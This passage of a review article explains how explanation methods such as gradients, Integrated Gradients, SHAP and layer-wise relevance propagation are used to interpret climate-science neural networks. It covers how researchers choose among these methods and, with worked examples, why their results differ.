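# Choosing an explanation method in applied science, and whether scientific conclusions survive the choice

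## What explanation maps are and what climate scientists conclude from them

An explanation method scores each input of a trained neural network for its role in a prediction. In climate science the inputs are mostly values on a grid that covers the globe, so the scores can be drawn as a world map, called an explanation map, whose colours mark the places that mattered for the prediction. Without an explanation method, a network is a "black box" that produces an output with no account of how it arose. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, classed 132 of 178 machine-learning publications from three major journals as black-box applications. Papers with explanation methods appear in their sample only from 2020, though they caution that the count is not a systematic survey.

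Many explanation methods now exist. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding the right XAI method* (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence) that different methods can identify different inputs as important to a network's decision and so lead to different scientific conclusions. A published finding about the climate may therefore depend partly on which method the researchers used.

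### How a network learns from climate maps

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the known answers.

In *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to forecast whether Seattle would be warmer or colder than normal three months ahead. The input was one month's map of sea-surface temperature anomalies (departures from the long-term average) on a grid of 45 by 90 boxes. They fed the 4,050 values into the network as a single row, with zeros for land, and passed them through two layers of eight nodes each. The network output the likelihoods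 of a warm and a cold anomaly. They trained it on 672 samples from 1950 to 2005 and tested it on 168 from 2006 to 2019.

The network learns only from the association between ocean maps and later temperatures in Seattle, without any equations for heat or wind. Because the map's boxes are entered as a single row, the network also starts with no information about which boxes are neighbours. Another common design, the convolutional network, keeps the map intact and scans it through small windows.

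The Seattle network performs classification, which means it sorts each input into one of a few categories. A regression network instead predicts a quantity, such as a temperature in degrees. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, observe that categories make an explanation easier to interpret, because the scores count as evidence for one class against another. A continuous output has no such boundary. The reader of the map wants to know whether a region raised or lowered the predicted value, and by how much, so a method that loses the sign leaves out much of the answer. Many of the methods became popular in classification, where losing the sign is less serious.

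Training examples often come from a physical climate model, a simulation built on the equations of the atmosphere and ocean. The observational record is short, but a simulation can be rerun from slightly different starting conditions to produce as many alternative histories as computing resources allow. Bommer and colleagues, for instance, used 40 simulations from one such model, each covering 1920 to 2080, for a total of 6,440 yearly maps.

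Researchers call both the network and the simulation a "model", which makes the two easy to confuse. An explanation map describes the network, not the simulation, whose treatment of clouds or sea ice may be why a pattern appears in the training data. When a physical climate model goes wrong, scientists can often trace the fault to a particular component, such as the cloud scheme, as O'Loughlin and colleagues describe. Explanation maps, by contrast, relate a network's inputs to its output without examining its internal parts. A network also learns the errors of the simulations it is trained on. If every simulation in the training set misplaces a rain belt, a perfectly faithful map will show the network relying on the misplaced belt.

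### What an explanation map shows

The methods in this field are mostly post hoc and local. "Post hoc" means that the method runs after training and does not change the network. Linear regression does not need a post hoc method because its coefficients can be read directly. "Local" means that each map explains one prediction from one input, even if the map covers the whole globe.

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, trained a network to tell El Niño from La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a natural swing in tropical Pacific temperature. They made a separate local map for every month, which let them compare individual events. The high scores lay in the eastern Pacific for an El Niño event in 1998 and in the central Pacific for one in 1987, matching the two types of El Niño that oceanographers distinguish.

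Scientists usually average many local maps into a composite before they draw conclusions, and this involves further choices. Toms and colleagues divided each map by its highest score so that every month would count equally, and Barnes and colleagues averaged only the 63 correct forecasts in which their network was most confident. A composite can also hide differences between maps. The tropical Pacific dominates the Seattle composite, yet one individual map has its high scores in a small patch of the midlatitude eastern Pacific.

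What a bright colour means depends on the method. A sensitivity method measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. An attribution method, which some papers call a "salience method", divides the prediction into contributions from each input. "Attribution" here has no connection with attributing climate change to human causes. The two methods can give very different results at the same spot. For example, if a patch of ocean is at exactly its normal temperature this month, it may contribute nothing to the forecast, even though a small warming there would change the forecast a lot.

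The sensitivity methods most common in climate papers are these:

- Gradient, also known as saliency, computes the change in the output for a slight change in each input.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.
- NoiseGrad adds the noise to the network's weights instead of the input.
- FusionGrad adds noise to both.

Among attribution methods, four names recur:

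- Input times gradient multiplies each input's gradient by the input's own value.
- Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients on the way from a baseline, a reference input such as a zero field, to the actual input.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction backward through the network and divides it among the inputs by a chosen rule.
- SHAP, a family of methods, estimates each input's average contribution over combinations of the other inputs.

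### What scientists conclude from the maps

The most modest use of an explanation map is to check that a network is right for physical reasons. A network can do well on its test data through an accident of the sample, and a map may expose this. The El Niño network of Toms and colleagues classified every test month correctly, and the composite of its LRP maps concentrated on the tropical Pacific, where El Niño occurs. The test was deliberately easy. The index used to define El Niño months is an average of sea-surface temperature over a box in the tropical Pacific, so the researchers knew roughly where the relevance scores should fall.

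Toms and colleagues also proposed that the explanation could be the scientific result, with the prediction only a means of getting it. The Seattle study works this way. Its network was right in only 62 percent of test cases, which is poor for forecasting, but it was right in 82 percent of the tenth it was most confident about. Barnes and colleagues took this as a sign that some states of the ocean make the weather more predictable than others, and used LRP to find out which. The El Niño region stood out, and they concluded that it was a dominant source of predictability for Seattle that far ahead.

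In regression, scientists can conclude whether an input raised or lowered the output. Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback*, studied how strongly the Earth sheds extra heat to space for each degree of warming. They trained a convolutional network on physical climate models to predict this heat loss from a world map of surface temperature, then applied it to reconstructions of observed temperature up to 2025. The feedback, which is negative when the climate is stable, went from about −3 watts per square metre per degree in the three decades around the mid-1990s to about −2 more recently. To find the places responsible, they computed SHAP values for each grid box and measured how these varied with global temperature over 30-year windows. The local results sum to the global feedback. By this measure, the subtropical Northeast Pacific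 accounted for about 30 percent of the weakening between 1981–2010 and 1996–2025.

When a map does not match what the field expects, researchers sometimes conclude that a mechanism deserves study. Rugenstein, Van Loon and Barnes (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained on Internal Variability Predict Forced Response of TOA*, trained a similar network on natural climate fluctuations alone and found that it could also predict the radiation at the top of the atmosphere (TOA) under strong climate change. Their explanation maps attributed this skill to physically meaningful regions, but at much smaller spatial scales than climate scientists currently assume. If the atmosphere does behave this way, it matters for how researchers estimate future warming.

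### What the network uses, what the data contain, what causes what

Saying that the North Pacific matters for El Niño can mean three things: that a network relies on temperatures there, that those temperatures correlate with El Niño, or that they cause it. The El Niño composite of Toms and colleagues has a faint patch of relevance in the North Pacific, well outside the box that defines the index. Taken at face value, the patch means that the network's output depended partly on North Pacific temperatures. Toms and colleagues suggest that this is because of a well-known correlation between temperatures there and the tropical signal. Neither the network's dependence nor the correlation implies that the North Pacific causes El Niño.

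Each step needs its own evidence. To get from the map to the network, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network actually uses. Getting from the network to the data is difficult because climate inputs are strongly correlated. Neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together, and distant ones often do too. A network may use one patch and neglect another that carries almost the same information, while a second network, trained on the same data and equally accurate, does the reverse. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a region holds no useful information. High accuracy also doesn't show that a network has learned the right sensitivities to its inputs. Higgs and colleagues make this point about chaotic systems, where errors grow slowly in calm conditions, so a network can forecast well there with many different, wrong internal sensitivities. If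 the data come from simulations, there is a further step from the simulated climate to the real one.

Barnes and colleagues state that their method "alone does not account for causation", since the maps only locate the inputs that provide predictability. They leave the mechanism to a scientist who knows the field and can follow how the ocean and atmosphere evolve after the highlighted state. They and others use the word "driver" for highlighted regions, which tends to blur the distinction between predicting an outcome and causing it.

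In the feedback study, the network of Van Loon and colleagues attributed the overall size of the feedback mostly to land temperatures, possibly because land warms more strongly. They did not treat this attribution as a physical finding, and used the maps only to study changes over time. They also warn that the network may place a contribution where the temperature and radiation change, even when the cause lies elsewhere. For example, low clouds over the eastern Pacific might be responding to warming in the far west of the ocean. The network cannot distinguish a local cause from a remote one using only its inputs and outputs.

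So they went back to a physical climate model and ran five new simulations in which the surface of the Northeast Pacific stayed at its 1979 temperatures. They compared these with ten in which it followed the observed record. With the region held fixed, the low-cloud part of the feedback did not weaken as much, and by 1993–2022 the total feedback was stronger too. This is causal evidence for the region's role, but it comes from a single model, which they suspect is particularly sensitive to ocean temperature patterns. The 30 percent share is still based on the SHAP values.

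### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

Researchers cannot check an explanation map the way they can check a forecast for Seattle by waiting three months, because no instrument records how much each of 4,050 grid boxes contributed to a network's output. They can inspect all the network's weights, but they need the explanation method to summarise the weights' combined effect for a given input. Bommer and colleagues argue that an exact answer would require either perfect knowledge of how the network handles its information or a network engineered so that the answer is known, and ordinary research has neither. They add that the methods rest on different mathematical ideas, so each would have its own correct answer. Higgs and colleagues reach the same view from a system whose equations they know completely. Even there, they find no single true explanation, only a separate reference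 for each family of methods.

In practice, scientists usually ask whether the highlighted regions make physical sense. This check is useful for catching some gross failures, but it tests the explanation method, the network and the science together. A map can look right because it agrees with what the scientist already believed, even though the network relies on something else, and an odd-looking map may accurately describe a badly trained network.

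Checking explanation maps against prior knowledge is least effective in the search for new mechanisms, where the maps could be most useful, because prior knowledge cannot confirm a new mechanism. The fine-scale regions that Rugenstein, Van Loon and Barnes found could come from the atmosphere, from the way their network happened to solve the task, or from the explanation method. The network works across different physical climate models, which suggests that it learned something general but does not specifically support the scale of the pattern. In the later feedback study, which follows much the same approach, Van Loon and colleagues call their SHAP maps noisy and rely on the large-scale patterns, which held up when they changed the network's design or its training data.

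## How practitioners choose an explanation method

Barnes and colleagues explained their Seattle network with LRP, while Van Loon and colleagues used SHAP for the radiative feedback. Either group could have used the other's method, or several others, on its own network. Two research teams have asked people who use explanation methods how they choose one, and found that they often chose out of habit or convenience and did little testing. Neither team studied climate scientists, so the evidence about how they choose is mostly indirect and comes from counts of the methods used in published papers.

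### The reasons people give

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Each described a recent project and ticked the reasons for choosing the method. Eighteen said that it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and only ten that rigorous research and testing backed it. Eight mentioned a user-friendly interface for the people who would read the explanations.

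With so few respondents, the gap between ease and popularity as reasons means nothing, and the gap between ease and rigour is only a rough indication. The four published reasons also don't include the method's fit to the question, which a scientist might hope to see. Respondents could tick several answers, so someone who cited ease may have cared about rigour too.

Fifteen respondents (44.1 percent) did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight did not know which method to choose. Twelve had used a quantitative measure to check that their explanations were correct, and fifteen had compared them with expert knowledge. Eight had made no check. Five of these expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations, and the other three were unsure.

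Moshkovitz and colleagues left nine other people out of these figures because those nine used only models simple enough to read directly, with no post hoc method. Six of the nine cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice. Perhaps people who care most about rigour avoid post hoc methods, though nine answers are too few to establish that.

Although popularity guided many choices, most people had not ended up with the same few methods. Among methods that score a model's inputs, the survey found 24 mentions of 16 different techniques. "Popular" probably means popular among close colleagues, or in one type of application.

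### What people do when two methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) began with interviews of 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said that they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

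To judge whether explanations disagreed, the interviewees compared the five or ten inputs with the highest scores, and the order and sign of those scores. Krishna and colleagues later turned these criteria into numerical measures. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. Differences in the raw scores did not bother the interviewees, because 24 of the 25 thought scores from different methods were not comparable.

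The team then ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. The participants saw explanations of a network that predicted the risk scores given by COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The network had seven inputs, such as age and the number of earlier offences. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, each pair showing how two methods explained the same prediction. They said how far the charts agreed and, unless they saw complete agreement, which one they would rely on. They could also answer "it depends", and did so in 38 percent of cases.

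In 68 percent of their answers, participants said that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. According to the main text, the team picked the examples to show various levels of agreement, but according to an appendix, for each pair of methods it picked the case where the two rankings were most alike. If the appendix is right, typical cases would have shown more disagreement.

When participants saw some disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and input times gradient 7.0 percent of the time. (KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that works on any model, because it needs only the inputs and outputs.) Each method appeared in only five of the 15 possible pairs, so these percentages must refer to the cases in which the method was offered. There were about 40 such cases per method if everyone answered every question.

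The most common reason for choosing KernelSHAP, at 36 percent, was that SHAP is better for tabular data. Another 25 percent of the reasons concerned familiarity, and 14 percent concerned the quality of the algorithm. These categories overlap. For example, the team counted one remark as being about suitability for tables, but it said that SHAP "is more commonly used" for them, which is about popularity. Appeals to theory also relied on reputation. People who preferred Integrated Gradients mostly said that its paper was better or showed improvements over older methods, but nobody had tested it on the network they were explaining.

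Participants also chose methods based on the explanations they were shown. Of the reasons for preferring SmoothGrad, 58 percent concerned the explanation itself, for instance that the signs matched the participant's intuition. University participants appealed to intuition more often than those from industry (40 versus 26 percent), while industry participants more often cited a method's theory or its paper (42 versus 25 percent).

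At the end, Krishna and colleagues asked participants about their own work, and 14 described how they dealt with disagreement between explanations. Seven used a personal heuristic, such as picking a favourite algorithm or one with well-documented code. Five (36 percent) had no way to resolve it. Two used a measure of faithfulness or something similar. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent of participants rely on ad hoc rules or are uncertain, refers to 12 of these 14 people, not to all 25 participants.

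### Whether this evidence applies to climate science

Bommer and colleagues write that practitioners often choose a method because it is popular or easy to access. They cite only the study by Krishna and colleagues for this. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) shorten the claim to "Choice by popularity or easy access" in the slides for their conference talk, *Evaluation of explainable AI solutions in climate science*. The slides cite the same study but omit "often".

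One small study from outside the field is limited evidence for this. Its interviewees worked in technology and finance, and its online participants were data scientists, engineers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who judged a table with seven inputs. The Seattle network has 4,050 inputs, most of them strongly correlated with their neighbours. The study tested six methods but not LRP, which several of the best-known climate papers use, so the results don't show how LRP would have performed.

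The task also differed from a scientist's decision, because participants had to pick between two conflicting charts, whereas a scientist planning a paper has yet to run anything. The study came closest to that decision when experienced participants were asked which methods they preferred and why. Some mentioned ease of use and standard code, but others mentioned theory, or said that a method captured what they wanted to know. The study best supports a narrower claim, that people seldom settle a disagreement with a test.

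The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which came three years after the claim, is better evidence for it because they asked people directly why they had chosen their methods. But about two thirds of the respondents worked in computer science or related fields. Healthcare was the only applied field they listed separately, and the remaining fifth or so came under "other fields". Very few of the respondents, if any, were climate scientists.

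The claim about climate science is a plausible extrapolation from these two studies. Climate scientists have the same software and the same shortage of correct answers to compare with, and they are further from the research on explanation methods than most of the people studied. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of explanation methods in Earth science by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, warns that Earth scientists may lack the technical background to judge the methods critically. It describes much of the use so far as superficial, with researchers applying tools without adapting them enough to the problem. A survey of climate scientists would be easy to run and would do more to settle the question than further argument.

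### Which methods Earth scientists use

Several reviews have counted the explanation methods used in published papers, and SHAP is usually the most common. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024) covers 285 papers up to 2023, of which 57.9 percent used model-agnostic methods, which work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. SHAP was the most popular method, and LRP was one of the two most common methods designed for a particular kind of model. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) reviews 207 papers in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft, and also finds that SHAP was used most often.

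A count across the sciences gives SHAP an even larger lead. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) searched a database for papers that use explanations to form new scientific hypotheses. It found 1,151 articles, cut these to 111 with the help of language models, and checked those by hand. Of the 56 that used an explanation method, 39 used SHAP. But SHAP was the only method named in the search terms, which also included the general phrases "explainable artificial intelligence" and "interpretable machine learning". The search could easily have missed a paper that used LRP and contained neither phrase. The researchers say they did not set out to measure SHAP's share.

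The most informative count for climate science is by Huang and colleagues, who looked at which methods go with which models. They found 863 publications on explanation methods in Earth science, with rapid growth since 2020 and more than 300 in 2024 alone. For the pairings they analysed 258 open-access articles from leading journals, leaving out the least-cited fifth. Four methods stand out for tree models, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits on the inputs:

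- SHAP.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single input.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input and records how much the error grows.
- Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies.

For neural networks, methods that use the model's internal structure dominate, a group that includes the gradient methods and LRP.

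Much of SHAP's overall lead comes from studies in which researchers fitted tree models to tables of soil or river data, for example, so it is weak evidence of which methods researchers use for networks trained on climate maps. The counts also don't show why researchers chose a method, since someone who compared five methods before choosing SHAP adds as much to the total as someone who never considered another.

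### Why convenient methods spread

Part of the pattern comes from technical constraints rather than habit. Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly as an input changes. A tree model's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and Krishna and colleagues had to leave out all four of their gradient methods when they explained tree models. LRP in its usual form needs the layers of a neural network. Someone with a tree model therefore has a short list of methods to choose from, with SHAP near the top. Someone with a neural network can use nearly every method, so convenience can influence the choice more.

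Computing time narrows the choice further. Huang and colleagues report that explaining one prediction typically takes one or two seconds with LRP, 22 seconds with LIME and 108 seconds with SHAP. These times depend heavily on the network, the computer and the version of the method. If they held for the 6,440 yearly maps in Bommer and colleagues' data, explaining all the maps would take two to four hours with LRP and about eight days with SHAP. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, ten people reported trouble with the computing resources or data that the methods needed.

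Much of this computing time is due to the number of inputs. SHAP considers combinations of inputs, and seven inputs have only 128 combinations, so Krishna and colleagues could use them all to calculate exact values. For the 4,050 boxes of the Seattle network, the number of combinations has more than 1,200 digits, so researchers have to sample them or use an approximation designed for networks. The participants who thought SHAP was the right method for a table may well have been correct, but the reason does not apply to a world map.

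Software narrows the choice further. A method with a maintained package takes an afternoon to try, whereas one that exists only as equations in a paper may take weeks. Only four respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues complained that they could not find easy off-the-shelf code, which may be because most people never considered a method that lacked it. Users also inherit a package's default settings. Bommer and colleagues explain, for example, that the default values for one common LRP rule keep only positive contributions. A scientist who accepts them gets a map that leaves out evidence against the prediction, and may not realise that this was a choice. Nine survey respondents said that it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

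Researchers also copy earlier papers in their field. Bommer and colleagues list seven climate studies from 2021 and 2022 as examples of work with LRP, SHAP-type values and similar methods. Barnes, who co-authored the El Niño and Seattle papers, also co-authored three of these. When a small group publishes early and often, its working methods become the model for newcomers, who can cite its papers as precedent. Reusing a method can be sensible, but ten papers that use the same method may all result from one decision, made when there were fewer methods to choose from.

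Peer review probably also encourages authors to use methods already familiar in their field. A reviewer who knows LRP is unlikely to question it, but may ask for a page of justification for a method that nobody in the field has used, so a cautious author will choose the familiar one. This is a guess, since neither survey covered reviewers.

These habits persist partly because a bad choice of method is harder to notice than a bad forecast. Comparison with expert knowledge, one of the most common checks in the survey, favours methods whose maps look familiar. People who cannot tell good explanations from bad have little to go on except ease of use and reputation, so it is reasonable for them to choose the popular method.

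### What convenience is worth

Choosing the convenient method can be reasonable. Code with thousands of users has had many of its errors found and fixed, while a scientist who programs an obscure method alone may introduce new errors that are hard to notice without a correct map for comparison. Popular methods have also attracted more criticism, so their weaknesses are better known. For instance, Huang and colleagues report that correlated inputs disturbed LIME more than SHAP in a study with few samples.

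Using a shared method makes studies easier to compare. If two groups explain their networks with the same version of LRP and find different regions, the difference probably comes from the networks or the data. If they use different methods, it could also come from the methods. A fast method leaves time for other checks, such as retraining the network ten times to see whether the pattern holds. A group that can explain a prediction in one second can do this, and it may be more useful than a single run of a slower method with a stronger theoretical basis.

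A method's popularity may be some evidence of its quality. Huang and colleagues judge from the evaluation studies they collected that SHAP and LRP generally perform well, though no method is best everywhere. Users seem satisfied too. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. But satisfaction is weak evidence of quality. As the team points out, satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and earlier research found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

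Well-tested code is not enough reason to choose an explanation method. Testing shows that a program calculates what the method defines, but not whether that quantity answers the scientist's question. Even a perfectly reliable gradient package measures only how sensitive a prediction is to its inputs, so a scientist who wants to know how much the North Atlantic contributed to a prediction needs a different method.

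Studies that share a method are easier to compare, but they also share its faults. If five groups use a rule that hides negative contributions, all five will publish maps without them, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The fault will go unnoticed unless someone uses a different method.

A method's good results on one kind of data may also be a poor guide to how well it works on another. Huang and colleagues point out that methods which change inputs independently of each other can create physically implausible cases. Changing one column in a table of loan applications may do little harm, but changing one box on a map of ocean temperature can leave it several degrees warmer than the water around it. The training data contained no such state, so the resulting score partly reflects how the network behaves on physically impossible inputs.

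How much the choice of method matters depends on the conclusion. For a rough check that a network uses the tropical Pacific to identify El Niño, almost any established method will probably do, and it is sensible to choose the easiest. That choice is harder to justify when a paper's main result is the sign of a contribution in one region, or a small patch that no theory predicts. The data scientists interviewed had often seen methods differ on such details, and ease of use is no reason to believe one method's map over another's.

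## What each method computes and why the answers differ

Two explanation methods can disagree about a prediction even when both work correctly, because they calculate different quantities. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. Suppose x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second, so a sensitivity method ranks the second higher. An attribution method ranks the first higher because that investment accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

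The investment formula is linear, so the effect of each amount doesn't depend on the other. In a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, so there are several reasonable ways to divide the prediction among the inputs. The product f = x₁x₂ is about the simplest function with this property. At (2, 3) its output is 6, but it would be 0 if either input were 0. Below, f is the output to explain, and d is the number of inputs.

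### Gradient and input times gradient

The gradient is the slope of the output as one input changes and the others stay the same:

Gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The function x₁x₂ has slope x₂ with respect to x₁ and slope x₁ with respect to x₂. Its gradient at (2, 3) is therefore (3, 2), so x₁ ranks first. Higgs and colleagues point out that weather forecasters already use the equivalent quantity for physical models, called adjoint sensitivity, to see how a forecast depends on its starting conditions. Some software reports only the size of the gradient, so readers can't tell whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output.

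A zero gradient is easy to misread. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes around 2, but it does not measure how the output rose from 0 to 1.

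Input times gradient is the simplest attempt to measure that:

Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input estimates what each input contributes compared with a value of zero, assuming the slope is constant between zero and the input's current value. This assumption holds for a linear formula, so the scores are exact. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the scores are (6, 6), which sum to 12 although the output is 6. The slope for x₁ is 3 only because x₂ is 3, and the slope for x₂ is 2 only because x₁ is 2, so each input gets credit for the whole product.

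This method implicitly uses zero as its baseline. Climate scientists usually standardise their inputs, which makes zero the average state, so a grid box whose value is close to its average gets a score close to zero.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients to cope with flat stretches and changing slopes. The user picks a baseline x′, and the method moves all the inputs from the baseline to their actual values together, in a straight line:

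Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope along the path from the baseline, and the first factor is how far the input moved. Each score measures how much an input contributed to the difference between this prediction and the baseline prediction.

For the function x₁x₂, a point a fraction α of the way from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 3) has the values 2α and 3α. The slope for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 along the path, and x₁ moves by 2, so its score is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ moves by 3, so its score is also 3.

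With a baseline of (1, 1), the inputs along the path are x₁ = 1 + α and x₂ = 1 + 2α. The slope for x₁ averages 2 and x₁ moves by 1, which gives 2. The slope for x₂ averages 1.5 and x₂ moves by 2, which gives 3. Now x₂ ranks first, although the gradient ranked x₁ first for the same function at the same point, because the comparison is different. For a climate map, the baseline might be a field of zeros or a past climate, and this choice can change the resulting map considerably.

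The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Here the sums are 6 − 0 = 6 and 6 − 1 = 5. For the function that goes flat, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the input a score of 1, as completeness requires.

Computers approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the scores' total within 5 percent of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The error shrinks as steps are added. For x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, their summation formula gives (6, 6) with one step, the same as input times gradient, (3.15, 3.15) with 20 steps, and (3.03, 3.03) with 100. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the correct total and adding steps if they don't.

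### Shapley values and their approximations

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on it, with the inputs as players and the prediction as winnings. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Then the score of input i is

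φᵢ = Σ s!(d − s − 1)!/d! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The weights have a simple meaning. Switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in random order, and note how much the output changes when input i has its turn. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders.

For x₁x₂ with a baseline of (1, 1), if x₁ is switched first, the output rises from 1 to 2, and x₂ then takes it from 2 to 6. If x₂ is switched first, the output rises from 1 to 3, and x₁ then takes it from 3 to 6. The changes for x₁ are 1 and 3, which average 2, and those for x₂ are 4 and 2, which average 3. With a baseline of (0, 0), the first switch does nothing and the second adds 6, so each input averages 3. Both results match Integrated Gradients.

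Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different scores even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), evaluated at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients moves both inputs together, so x₁ is smaller all the way and gets all the credit, (1, 0). The Shapley value switches the inputs one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both have been switched, so they share the credit equally, (½, ½). Both pairs of scores sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

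Shapley values also depend on how the method treats absent inputs. The usual approach replaces them with baseline values, regardless of the inputs that remain. The conditional version instead averages the output over cases in the data that match the remaining inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the inputs are independent.

If two patches of ocean always have the same temperature and a network uses only the first, replacing values gives the first patch all the credit. The conditional version splits the credit equally, because knowing the second patch's temperature reveals the first's. A scientist who wants to know what the network uses needs to replace values, while one who wants to know which patches carry information may prefer the conditional version. But replacing values can create the physically implausible inputs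 that Huang and colleagues warn about.

Instead of using all 2ᵈ combinations of inputs, KernelSHAP runs the network on a sample of them and fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per input. It weights a combination of s inputs by

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when no inputs or all inputs are present, which forces the scores to satisfy completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit uses every combination.

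DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's layers. For each node, it divides the change in output by the change in input, both measured from the baseline, and multiplies these ratios backward through the network, as the earlier method DeepLIFT does. GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. Despite its name, it moves the inputs together in straight lines, so with a single zero baseline it gives (1, 0) for the minimum function, which is not the Shapley value.

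### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the output among the nodes of the previous layer, then divides each node's share among the nodes that feed into it, and so on back to the inputs. The scores describe how the network's chain of weighted sums produced the output.

Let zᵢₖ be the contribution of node i to node k in the next layer, which is the value of node i times the weight of the connection. Let Zₖ be the total of all contributions to node k, and Rₖ the share, or relevance, that node k has received. The z-rule gives node i

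Rᵢ = Σₖ (zᵢₖ / Zₖ) × Rₖ

so a node that supplied a third of a sum gets a third of the relevance. If large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, Zₖ is close to zero and the shares become enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε:

Rᵢ = Σₖ zᵢₖ / (Zₖ ± ε) × Rₖ

where ε takes the sign of Zₖ. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

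Rᵢ = Σₖ (α × zᵢₖ⁺/Zₖ⁺ − β × zᵢₖ⁻/Zₖ⁻) × Rₖ, with α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. With the common default of α = 1 and β = 0, the negative part disappears.

A composite rule uses different rules in different layers. Bommer and colleagues apply the epsilon rule in the middle of the network and a gamma rule closer to the input. The gamma rule strengthens positive weights without discarding negative ones. For the input layer, they use a rule that accounts for the lowest and highest possible input values.

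LRP cannot score x₁x₂ as it stands, because a formula has no layers. Someone has to build a network that computes it, and the scores may depend on how. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The two networks give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. In the first network, the final node receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and a constant of −1. If the z-rule ignores the constant, x₁ scores 1.5 and x₂ scores −0.5. In the second network, the constant comes a layer earlier, so the final node receives 2 and −1, and these are also the scores. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, because it depends only on the function the network computes.

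The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 assigns scores of (1, 0) to the inputs of both networks. The second input gets a score of 0, as if it had no effect, even though it lowered the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a defect if an explanation depends on how a network implements its function, since two training runs could produce the same function with different weights. This objection is fair when a scientist wants to know how the inputs relate to the output. It is weaker when the goal is to audit what happens inside a particular network, which Higgs and colleagues consider the better use of LRP.

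### SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

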